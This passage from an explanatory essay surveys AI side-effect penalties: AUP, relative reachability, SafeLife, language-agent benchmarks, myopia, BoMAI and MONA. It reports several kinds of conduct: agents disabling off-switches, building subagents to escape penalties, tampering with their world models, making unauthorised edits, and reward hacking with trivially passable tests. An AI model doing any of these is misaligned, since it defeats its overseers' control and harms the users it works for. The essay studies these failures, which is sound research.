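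With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and AUP did well on all three levels. On the sushi and vase levels, a badly designed penalty caused the trouble, since agents without a penalty mostly behaved well.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five levels. In four, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a belt without putting it back. AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67. The agent with no penalty and one version of AUP learned without a model, while the other agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

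| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
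| AUP, decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The comparison is stronger evidence about baselines than about whether AUP is better than relative reachability. Turner and colleagues themselves expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it used a stepwise baseline and penalised increases in reachability. They also found that five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, which supports their view that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals are correlated.

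The model-free version failed on the off-switch because it compared only the immediate results of acting and waiting. After one step of waiting, the agent was still running and could disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now seemed to change very little.

In the future-tasks experiments, Krakovna and colleagues added levels where the agent had to collect coins and could reach them faster by pushing boxes into positions from which the boxes couldn't be retrieved. With two boxes, an agent with no extra reward caused two side effects per episode, and so did an agent rewarded for being able to return to the starting state. Collecting a coin already made it impossible to return, so pushing the boxes lost that agent no further reward. An agent using an exact version of the future-tasks method caused no side effects.

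With three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory. A version that approximated the values with a neural network still worked, but its agent caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward. On the sushi level, the baseline reduced the network version's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

### AUP in SafeLife

SafeLife, a benchmark that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), has billions of possible states instead of dozens. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Destroying one cell changes its neighbours, which can then change theirs, so damage can spread after the agent has left. SafeLife is therefore closer to recursive feedback than the gridworlds are.

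In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to build grey patterns or remove red cells. The reward ignored green cells, which the researchers used to score side effects by measuring, at the end of each episode, how far the green cells were from where they would have been without the agent. The agent never saw this score, which makes it an independent check on AUP's predictions.

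AUP used only one auxiliary goal here. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent another million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal. It then trained on its task with the AUP penalty, for 3.9 million steps in most cases. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

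| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | higher | 28% as large |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% as large |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% as large |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% as large | 39% as large |

The researchers also tried simply penalising differences from the starting state. This caused fewer side effects than AUP on the red-cell task and the task with more green cells, where little changed unless the agent changed it. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered around and usually earned no reward.

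AUP can therefore reduce side effects in a complicated world without always reducing performance, but considerable damage remained. The main comparison used the same levels for training and testing. In a separate set of runs, side effects tended to increase with more training levels, although even the worst AUP setting led to fewer side effects than having no penalty. AUP also reduces damage only after the agent has learned to respond to the penalty, so the agent can still make harmful mistakes during training.

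### Side effects of language-model agents

Newer agents built on large language models can edit files, send emails and run commands. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied these agents' side effects by testing finished systems. The tests usually look for specified harms or unauthorised actions, and don't calculate a general distance from a baseline.

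*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of permitted changes, and the test counted any others:

side effects = changes made − changes permitted.

The models made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, with rates from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble, such as when a user asks the agent to forward an email and two emails match the description. The agents were told to ask in such cases, but 38.8% of the time they made a change without asking. Violations were about twice as common when the item was part of a series or had related records in another tool as when it stood alone. A permission list doesn't measure how much harm a change did, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket and a cancelled series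 of meetings both count as violations.

In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for harm more directly, by making small changes to the wording of ordinary coding tasks and writing an automatic test for a particular harm in each. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can safely be run again. An agent met the requirement by emptying the original file, which the user hadn't asked it to touch. Recent agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95.1% of the 150 tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier agent had already succeeded and caused harm, so these figures don't estimate how often coding agents do damage in normal use.

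Some researchers also train language models to avoid side effects. *RLVP* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the task reward, as impact measures do, but its penalty counts broken rules, such as changing something without reading it first. In its small test tasks, violations fell almost to zero and the agents still usually succeeded. However, someone has to write the rules, and impact measures were meant to reduce the need for that. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses AUP to derive a method that keeps the long-run rate of observed violations near a chosen target.

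### Setting the weight

One way to choose the weight is to use the inequality for capped tasks. If u can't exceed 100 and the designer wants R to stay below 0.05, μ should be at least 2,000. This works only if the designer knows what a given value of R means. The AUP penalty for pushing the crate into the corner is easy to calculate (6/18), but the grocer can't infer from it which value would correspond to a rival shop closing.

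Researchers have set the weight by trial. In the 2018 gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score for true performance. That score, which the agent couldn't see, already included whether the vase broke. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but it doesn't show that someone who hadn't thought of the vase would find the right weight.

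In their 2020 work, they used the highest weight at which the agent could still earn its full task reward, or 90% of it for the neural-network version. This rule needs no list of harms. Turner and colleagues similarly suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never went to the goal. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equaled λ, which exceeded the reward of 1. In SafeLife, they increased the weight from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. Raising the final value to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and still higher values eventually made it stop moving.

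Lowering the penalty weight slowly doesn't guarantee that the first useful behaviour is safe. Suppose a careful plan has a task value of 60 and a harmful one has 100. If their penalties are 1 and 5, the agent does nothing at weights above 60, chooses the careful plan between 10 and 60, and chooses the harmful plan only below 10. But if the measure captures little of the difference between the plans and gives penalties of 4 and 5, the agent does nothing above 20 and chooses the harmful plan at every weight below 20, so it never chooses the careful one.

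A designer can discover this by trial only if the harm appears before the trial ends. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, an episode lasted at most 20 steps, and any side effect that counted happened within it. The grocer might try each weight for two weeks. If the agent starts a price war with the rival that has $3,000 in reserve and loses $100 a day, the rival still has $1,600 on day 14, so the weight looks safe and the grocer keeps it. The rival runs out of money on day 30.

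## Do small permitted effects add up to a small total?

A limit on each step of an agent's work doesn't limit what the steps add up to. Suppose a rule lets an agent change the world by at most 0.01 per step, on a scale where 1 is a serious change. If the agent uses its full allowance on each of n steps and the loop gain is g, the total effect is

0.01 · (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹).

The table gives this total after 100 steps, and the per-step limit that would have kept it to 1.

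| Loop gain | Total after 100 steps | Per-step limit for a total of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1.05 | 26 | 0.0004 |

In the middle row, effects simply add, so small effects can accumulate without any amplification. A gain above 1 makes the problem worse. A designer can fix this by setting a limit on the total and calculating the limit for each step from it, but that requires knowing the gain and the number of steps. With a gain of 1.05, doubling the run to 200 steps lowers the safe limit per step from 0.0004 to about 0.000003.

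The stepwise baseline makes accumulated effects easy to miss, because each comparison starts from a state that already includes the effects of every earlier action. Comparing against a world where the agent never acted would count their total, but it brings back the agent's incentive to offset them.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) applies similar reasoning to advanced agents. Developers can screen out actions that are harmful on their own, but they can't be certain that thousands or millions of optimised actions in a row are safe. Osogami would limit how many steps an agent may take without a human. In the simplest version, sequences of T steps count as low-risk once people know that all shorter sequences carry very low risk. Counting steps is practical because nobody has to observe the state of the world. But inferring the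 safety of longer sequences from shorter ones can fail when there is a threshold. In the earlier example of a loop whose gain rises with the size of the effect, an agent could push for 26 rounds and stop safely, but a 27th round would make the growth permanent.

### How far ahead to simulate

A one-step comparison can miss almost all of a delayed effect, as it did when an agent disabled its off-switch in the gridworld experiments. Turner and colleagues show how large the error can be for an agent whose only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, the total discounted reward is 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits one step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas comparing with being shut down would give a penalty of 250.

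The usual fix is to extend the two forecasts from the previous section, one with the action and one without, by k steps of doing nothing, and then compare them. Researchers call this an *inaction rollout*. In the off-switch example, a few steps are enough, because by then one simulated agent is running and the other is off.

A growing effect is harder to bound. Suppose an action has an effect of 0.01 that grows by 10% per step, and the agent may not take any action with a predicted effect above 0.05. The predicted effect is about 0.03 after 10 steps, which is allowed, but about 138 after 100 steps, which is not. The agent may take the action only if the prediction covers fewer than 17 steps.

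Delayed effects require a rollout even without feedback. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent drops a vase from a tall building. Any window longer than the fall gives the right answer in this case. With a gain above 1, however, the predicted effect keeps growing with k, so no window is long enough to determine its size.

Looking only at a distant step can also miss a large effect that has already faded. The earlier pair of linked quantities, in which a change of 1 produced an effect of nearly 8 by the ninth round, is an example. At step 100 that effect is about 0.006. Turner and colleagues compared the two simulations at a single step. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead combined all future steps with a discount. If dₖ is the difference after k steps and always has the same sign, their penalty has the form

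(1 − γ) · (d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …).

A permanent difference of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.1. For an effect that starts at e and has a gain of g, the sum comes to

(1 − γ) · e / (1 − γg), if γg < 1.

With γ = 0.9, the effect of 0.01 that grows by 10% a step also gets a penalty of 0.1, although it grows without limit. The penalty stays finite whenever γ is below 1/g, which is about 0.91 here. With γ = 0.95, the penalty is infinite, so the agent would never take the action. Reachability can't exceed 1, so the growth would stop there in the actual measure, but discounting still reduces the weight of late effects. A permanent change that begins at step 100 keeps 37% of its weight when γ is 0.99 and less than 0.003% when γ is 0.9.

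A longer window also makes the forecast less reliable, because errors in the model compound along with the effect. If the true gain is 1.10 but the model's estimate could be anywhere from 1.08 to 1.12, the forecast is between 0.02 and 0.03 for step 10 and between 22 and 835 for step 100.

The simulation also becomes less realistic. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent simulated this way can jump but can't prepare to land, since it does nothing after the jump. For the peach agent, doing nothing means leaving yesterday's price on the sign, so a one-day discount would look like one lasting k days. With k = 100, the agent might never hold a sale. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's current policy after the action instead. This would let the sale end on time, but the penalty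 would depend on the policy it is supposed to shape.

In a chaotic world, every action appears to have large effects if the simulation runs long enough. Lindner and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma: with a high penalty weight the agent does nothing, and with a low one it may do real harm, because the penalty can't separate that harm from ordinary chaotic change. The dilemma matters most when common actions such as moving set off the chaos. If only firing a weapon set it off, the agent could avoid firing and otherwise work normally.

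One possible fix is to compare the probabilities of outcomes, as in the earlier example of the voter's breakfast. Lindner and colleagues considered this promising in 2021 but knew of no impact measure that used it in practice. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person who walks into a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. An agent that always protected the vase from the person but broke it itself 10% of the time would leave the overall probability unchanged, so the comparison would miss the agent's effect. To catch this, Krakovna and colleagues would compare what happens with and without the agent's actions under the same random conditions, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. Even with the same randomness, two simulations of a chaotic world diverge, so neither comparison solves both problems.

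The experiments provide little evidence about long windows. Turner and colleagues ended their rollouts at step 9, in episodes of at most 20 steps. The version that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018 assumed a deterministic environment, so they couldn't test it on the off-switch level.

### Undoing earlier effects

The previous section described harmful offsetting, in which an agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back on the belt. Sometimes, though, people want an agent to undo what it did. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside.

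With a stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout leaves the door open. One step later, the vase will break by default, so the agent receives no further penalty for walking away and has no reason to close the door. A measure that also penalises increases in what the agent can achieve would discourage closing the door, since saving the vase is a change from the default.

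Feedback also gives the agent a deadline for reversing an effect. Suppose the agent tries to reverse the earlier effect of 0.01, which grows by 10% a step, under a limit of 0.01 per step. The agent can shrink the effect while it is below 0.1. At 0.1, each correction only cancels the growth, and above that the effect grows faster than the agent can reduce it. Without correction, the effect passes 0.1 at step 25, after which the safety limit prevents the agent from reversing it.

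Even when an effect can be undone, undoing it late can do harm. Naiff and Goel warn that people and other agents may have made decisions based on the change. Suppose the peach agent cuts its price in June and a café builds its summer menu around cheap peaches. If the agent raises the price again in August, the café may lose money that it would have kept if the price had never changed. A measure that compares the outcome with one in which the agent never acted still rewards the increase, unless it includes the café's losses. This harm comes from feedback, because it depends on how people responded to the agent's first action.

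Naiff and Goel think a short-term incentive to offset may be a reasonable compromise. The agent would choose a plan for the next τ steps and compare it with doing nothing over the same period. It would then have a reason to close the door before leaving, but no reason to reverse changes from months ago. The comparison would still leave out any effect that appears after τ steps.

Krakovna and colleagues instead propose that an agent should be free to undo an effect that was only a means to its task, such as the open door, but not one that was the purpose of the task, such as the rescued vase. They suggest using the never-acted baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step the vase stays off the belt, it won't put the vase back on the belt to avoid a penalty of 0.5 per step.

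Lindner and colleagues object that a reward this large could also outweigh the penalty for real harm in those states. Many tasks also have no single finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They propose a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which. The agent could undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal.

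This works for the door and the vase, but feedback makes the distinction harder to draw. If a successful peach sale leads a rival to start a price war, the price war is also a consequence of reaching the goal, so under the rule the agent would not offset it. Someone would have to mark which consequences people wanted. Lindner and colleagues called offsetting "still an unsolved problem" and said the field needed a new baseline.

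### Building a successor

An agent can also avoid a penalty by getting another machine to do the work. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) illustrates this with a robot on a grid. The robot earns its reward by reaching a blue button. Its penalty depends on how much its ability to reach a red button has changed, where that ability is γⁿ and n is the number of moves to the red button. The robot starts eight moves away, so if γ is 0.9, the value is 0.43. It can assemble nearby parts into a second robot, the *subagent*.

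Under the stepwise baseline, the robot builds the subagent without legs, programs it to wait two turns and then act freely, and attaches the legs last. Throughout, the robot could still reach the red button just as quickly, so its penalty is zero. It then does nothing. Since the penalty compares the robot's action with doing nothing, it stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

A longer inaction rollout partly closes this gap, because it simulates what the subagent does while the first robot stands still. The subagent then has to leave the first robot's ability to reach the red button unchanged, so the result is similar to using a world where the first robot never acted as the baseline.

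That baseline has a different loophole. Suppose it penalises only increases in ability, and the short route to the blue button passes close to the red one. Taking that route would increase the first robot's ability, so it has to go the long way round to avoid the penalty. The subagent can take the short route because the penalty measures only what the first robot could do. This works only if the first robot gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent would still obey an order such as "go south", its position would count toward the first robot's ability.

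The penalty still restricts the subagent somewhat. If the subagent's route ran over the red button, the first robot's ability to get the button pressed would rise as the subagent approached, since the robot would only have to wait. But the restriction is much weaker than before, because a penalty meant to stop the robot from gaining the power to do something now only stops the subagent from doing it.

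A penalty on losses is harder to avoid. Suppose the first robot gives its legs to the subagent. The first robot can no longer reach the red button itself, so it incurs a penalty unless the subagent will go there when ordered. An obedient subagent preserves the ability that the penalty was meant to protect. The table summarises Armstrong's conclusions.

| What the penalty counts | Never-acted baseline | Stepwise baseline |
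|---|---|---|
| Changes in facts about the world | subagent doesn't help | subagent avoids it |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | subagent doesn't help | subagent avoids it |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | subagent mostly avoids it | subagent avoids it |

AUP penalises both gains and losses, so the subagent has to be designed more carefully, to obey enough to prevent a loss but not enough to create a gain. Armstrong thinks a capable agent could manage this, since it only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. Relative reachability is more robust because it counts only losses. But Naiff and Goel note that a very powerful agent could take drastic actions and still keep all its old options, so gaining power weakens that measure too.

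An agent can use this loophole without spare parts. A robot that disabled its own ability to turn could walk straight past the red button, because it could no longer reach the button. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to act for it.

One reader who replied to Armstrong's essay traced the problem to the comparison with doing nothing. He or she considered removing that comparison, but noticed that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goal, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. Another reader doubted that simple measures would be robust in complex environments, and compared the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible when their son breaks a vase. A third, who had written a series of essays on impact, replied that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility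 was a distraction. The SafeLife results support the claim about simple measures for an agent working alone, but the experiments did not test whether an agent would build a successor to avoid its penalty.

The loophole exists even without feedback; feedback only increases the damage a successor can do once its effects start to compound. Comparing facts about the world with what they would have been if the agent had never acted closes the loophole, but this requires choosing which facts to compare and dealing with offsetting.

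### Many agents within their limits

Dividing the work among several agents can exceed a total limit even if nobody is trying to avoid it. Return to the shops that each respond to every other shop's price changes with a gain of 0.4, and let each shop's agent add one cent a day. With n shops, and as long as the denominator is positive, every price settles at

1 / (1 − 0.4 · (n − 1)) cents too high.

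This gives 1.7 cents for two shops and 5 cents for three. With four shops, the prices never settle. Each agent changes only its own sign by one cent a day, so all four comply with a one-cent limit. Feedback causes the failure here, because without the responses every price would be only one cent too high.

Even without feedback, separate comparisons can also miss a harm that several agents cause together. Suppose three shops all cut their prices, and any two of them doing so would be enough to drive a fourth out of business. If one of the three had not cut its prices, the fourth shop would still have closed. Each shop's impact, measured separately, is therefore zero, although together they closed the fourth.

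In principle, we could fix both problems by giving the agents a shared limit, measured against a world in which none of them act. To keep three shops within one cent in total, each could add only a fifth of a cent a day. To set such a limit, though, someone has to know which agents exist and how they affect one another. Before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had intended to keep its agents isolated, so a joint forecast based on that plan would have left out their message board.

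Running more copies increases the risk even if they never interact. Osogami notes that running many copies of a randomised planner makes it more likely that one finds the best solution, and also that one exploits a loophole. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of finding a dangerous loophole, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand independent copies finds one.

### Errors and tampering in the world model

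Some errors in the world model cancel because they affect both forecasts equally. If the peach agent's model predicts sales ten kilos too low at every price, both forecasts are too low by ten and the difference between them is correct. An error in the gain doesn't cancel. The earlier section on weather described a network whose rate of error growth was about one-eighth of the true rate. If the agent's model had a similar error, it would predict that the effect that grows by 10% a step reaches 0.033 after 100 steps, when the true value is 138. A longer window helps little with this kind of error.

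An agent that chooses the plan with the lowest predicted penalty tends to choose one whose penalty its model has underestimated. Suppose it considers 100 plans that each have a true penalty of 1, and the model's estimates have independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.25, so the chosen plan's true penalty will be about four times the prediction. This happens even without feedback. One repair is to have a separate model, with different errors, check the chosen plan.

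Feedback can also keep an error from being discovered. Suppose rivals ignore price changes below 20 cents but match larger ones. If the peach agent makes only small changes, its data will show no response from rivals, and a model trained on those data may wrongly predict none for a change of 50 cents. The owner could test larger changes, but each test risks starting the price war that the model is supposed to predict.

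Feedback increases the harm that an agent can hide by slightly altering its own model, though the incentive to tamper, described earlier, exists without feedback. Reducing the model's gain from 1.1 to 1.0 lowers the predicted effect by only 0.001 at step 1, but lowers it from 138 to 0.01 at step 100.

Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's judgments of impact, without changing the agent's world model. They warn that the agent might learn to manipulate the classifier instead. In 2023 they found little research on how tampering or changes to the world model affect impact measures.

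Preventing the agent from changing the model removes the easiest form of tampering, but a model that never changes becomes outdated. If the grocer freezes the model while there are three shops, it will keep predicting that one extra cent a day leads to prices five cents too high. When a fourth shop opens and responds like the others, the prices no longer settle. If all four shops' prices started five cents too high, they would be more than a dollar too high 13 days later.

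## Does a short horizon keep an agent's effects short?

A *myopic agent* cares only about outcomes within a short horizon. Myopia appeals to safety researchers because an agent that gives no weight to next month has no reason to plan for it, for example by disabling its off-switch or driving a competitor out of business. This argument is only about incentives, and a myopic agent's actions can still have effects next month, though people can easily take the argument to rule them out.

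Suppose the peach agent can charge one of three prices. Its rival has $3,000 in reserve, and if the rival closes, the agent's shop earns $200 a day from then on.

| Price | Profit today | Rival's daily loss | Rival closes after | Profit over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $90 | $200 | 15 days | $18,350 |
| $3.00 | $120 | $100 | 30 days | $17,600 |
| $4.00 | $110 | $0 | never | $11,000 |

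An agent that adds up 100 days of profit charges $2.50, giving up $30 a day to drive the rival out of business sooner, while an agent that counts only today's profit charges $3.00. The second agent has no incentive to close the rival, and it would charge the same if the rival had unlimited savings. But it chooses $3.00 again every morning, and the rival still closes after 30 days.

Myopia does rule out harms that require a sacrifice first, such as the $2.50 price, but it also removes the restraint that comes from expecting later losses. Suppose that after the rival closes, shoppers drive to the next town and the agent's shop earns only $50 a day. Over 100 days, a price of $2.50 would then bring in $5,600, $3.00 would bring in $7,100, and $4.00 would bring in $11,000. The far-sighted agent would charge $4.00 and the rival would survive, while the myopic agent would still charge $3.00.

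The programs that priced the fly book were an extreme case, since neither looked ahead at all.

### Ways to shorten a horizon

Designers can make an agent myopic in several ways. They can lower the discount factor γ; when γ is zero, the agent values only the immediate reward. They can divide the agent's work into *episodes* of fixed length and have it maximise the reward within the current one. Or they can train it one step at a time, reinforcing each action only with the reward that immediately follows.

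A cut-off can change how an agent behaves just before it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when a budget runs out. In its example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's goodwill, which stands at 10 with one answer left to give. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, for an average of 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more goodwill than it has, so it counts either loss as 10. The averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so the assistant gives the detailed answer, and the user bears the other 90 points of the possible loss.

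*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes the most thorough use of episodes, a theoretical design called BoMAI, for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence". The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. The argument for safety has four steps.

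1. The agent chooses actions only to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves.
3. By then, it has already received all the reward for that episode.
4. So no particular change to the outside world would help it get more reward.

The second step assumes that no information can escape while the door is closed. The fourth also requires the agent to understand its situation, because it plans with whichever world model it considers most probable. If that model wrongly linked the agent's reward to events outside, the agent would have a reason to influence them.

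In a later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) prove that the agent's model eventually represents the outside world as irrelevant to its reward. The proof depends on a formal assumption that they tested empirically, and because the result holds only eventually, it gives no protection in early episodes. They also prove that the agent comes to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. This result assumes that the true description of the world is among the models the agent considers. To satisfy that assumption, the agent would have to simulate many versions of the entire world, so nobody could build it as specified.

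Even if all the assumptions hold, the operator leaves the room with whatever the agent wrote. Cohen and colleagues hope such an agent could propose groundbreaking medical research, which would be worth little if it had no effect outside the room. If the grocer asked a boxed agent for a pricing rule and used it for a year, the rule could start a price war. The agent would have no reason to want a price war, but it would have a reason to avoid recommending such a rule only if the operator noticed the danger before giving the reward.

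### How training can bring the long term back

An agent's stated objective can be myopic while its training rewards long-term effects. Suppose a chain has ten shops like the grocer's, each with an agent that learns from daily profit. Every quarter, head office replaces the least profitable agents with copies of the most profitable. After 90 days, an agent that happens to charge $2.50 has earned $16,350, compared with $15,600 for one that charges $3.00. Head office copies the first agent, so pricing that drives out rivals spreads even though no agent considers profit beyond the current day.

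Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this happens. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes, as in the retraining loops discussed earlier. For example, a system that predicts which articles people will click can become more accurate by improving its model of the audience or by changing the audience to be more predictable. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learning algorithm would not learn to act on it, even with ample training. They built two very simple tests to find out when a hidden incentive stops being hidden.

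In the prediction test, a system guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is its squared error. The best immediate guess is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is certain to be zero on the next step. The system makes a slightly larger error now to make its next prediction easier.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

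| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. With γ = 0 the agent should always defect, so cooperation is a sign that its training is rewarding long-term effects. Cooperation here stands for any sacrifice made to influence the future, so the word doesn't imply better behaviour.

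Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, much as the grocery chain does. The learners often failed when the population was large, and more frequent replacement also made failures more common.

Selection over a longer period explains part of this, but the learners sometimes failed even when replacement happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suspected a second cause, a correlation between an agent's current and previous moves. They tested this without a population, using Q-learning, the method used by the simulated pricing programs discussed earlier, with the discount factor γ set to 0. An agent that tends to repeat itself mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and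 mostly defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. It can therefore estimate that cooperating is at least as good, although defecting would give a higher reward in any given round. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating about 80–90% of the time. So setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, even in a game with two moves.

The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of any investment a learner makes goes to another learner. This reduced the failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, though with ten learners and replacement at every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

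It did not work in a larger simulation of news recommendation. The researchers built the simulation so that showing users a topic always increased their interest in it, so the results don't measure how strong this effect is on real news sites. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further. A change of training method can therefore strengthen such a shift while the performance measure stays the same.

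### Removing one route from the objective

A designer may want an agent to plan far ahead in most respects but never to use certain things as a means to its goal. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose marking part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that people can't easily specify what they want for it and that deliberate interference could easily do harm. Users' political beliefs are one example. The agent then evaluates each action a as if the delicate part, z, developed as it would under some default action ā:

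value of a = expected reward if the agent does a, but z develops as it would under ā.

In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes them into the river. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent calculates that the short path would be blocked whatever it did, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it responds to the delicate part of the world without trying to control it.

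An impact measure would penalise a change in the person's position, whereas the path-specific agent is indifferent to it. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues point out that several earlier proposals relied on this assumption without acknowledging it. One example of harm shows that something is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove stability.

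They demonstrated the problem in a version of the news simulation with users' preferences marked as delicate. Over 100 runs, preferences drifted less under the path-specific objective than under ordinary training, with about the same accuracy. Preferences still drifted because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Most people would want to limit the effect on users here, but removing the incentive only slowed the drift.

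The peach agent has the same problem. Suppose it plans 100 days ahead, with the rival's survival marked as delicate and $4.00 as the default price. The agent assumes the rival will stay open whatever price the agent charges, so it values the three prices at $9,000, $12,000 and $11,000 and charges $3.00. The myopic agent charged the same price, so the rival closes on the same day as before. If closing the rival would eventually hurt the grocer's own trade, the agent would ignore that too, because its objective excludes everything that follows from whether the rival survives.

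Path-specific objectives also need a causal model of how the delicate part would have developed under the default. Experiments alone generally can't provide this model beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to decide what is delicate, which requires the same value judgments as deciding which side effects count.

### MONA: one-step training with an overseer's foresight

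An agent trained only on immediate rewards is of little use for a task whose early steps pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep myopic training without losing the ability to do long tasks. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + expected future reward,

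where the second term comes from what actually happens later in training. MONA replaces that term with a judgment made in advance:

immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The approval is an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. It can come from a person, a model trained on people's ratings or a slow process such as a research project, but it must not depend on the observed consequences of the agent's action.

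MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, using at least two steps that work only in combination. In ordinary training, an agent can learn an early step that sets up the hack because the later reward reinforces it. MONA prevents the later reward from influencing the early step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control future states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by misleading a human rater about an action's consequences.

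"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both. The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had two steps per episode.

In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem, then code to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on good tests that it never saw. The researchers had prompted the model to begin as a "bad programmer", to leave room for improvement, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

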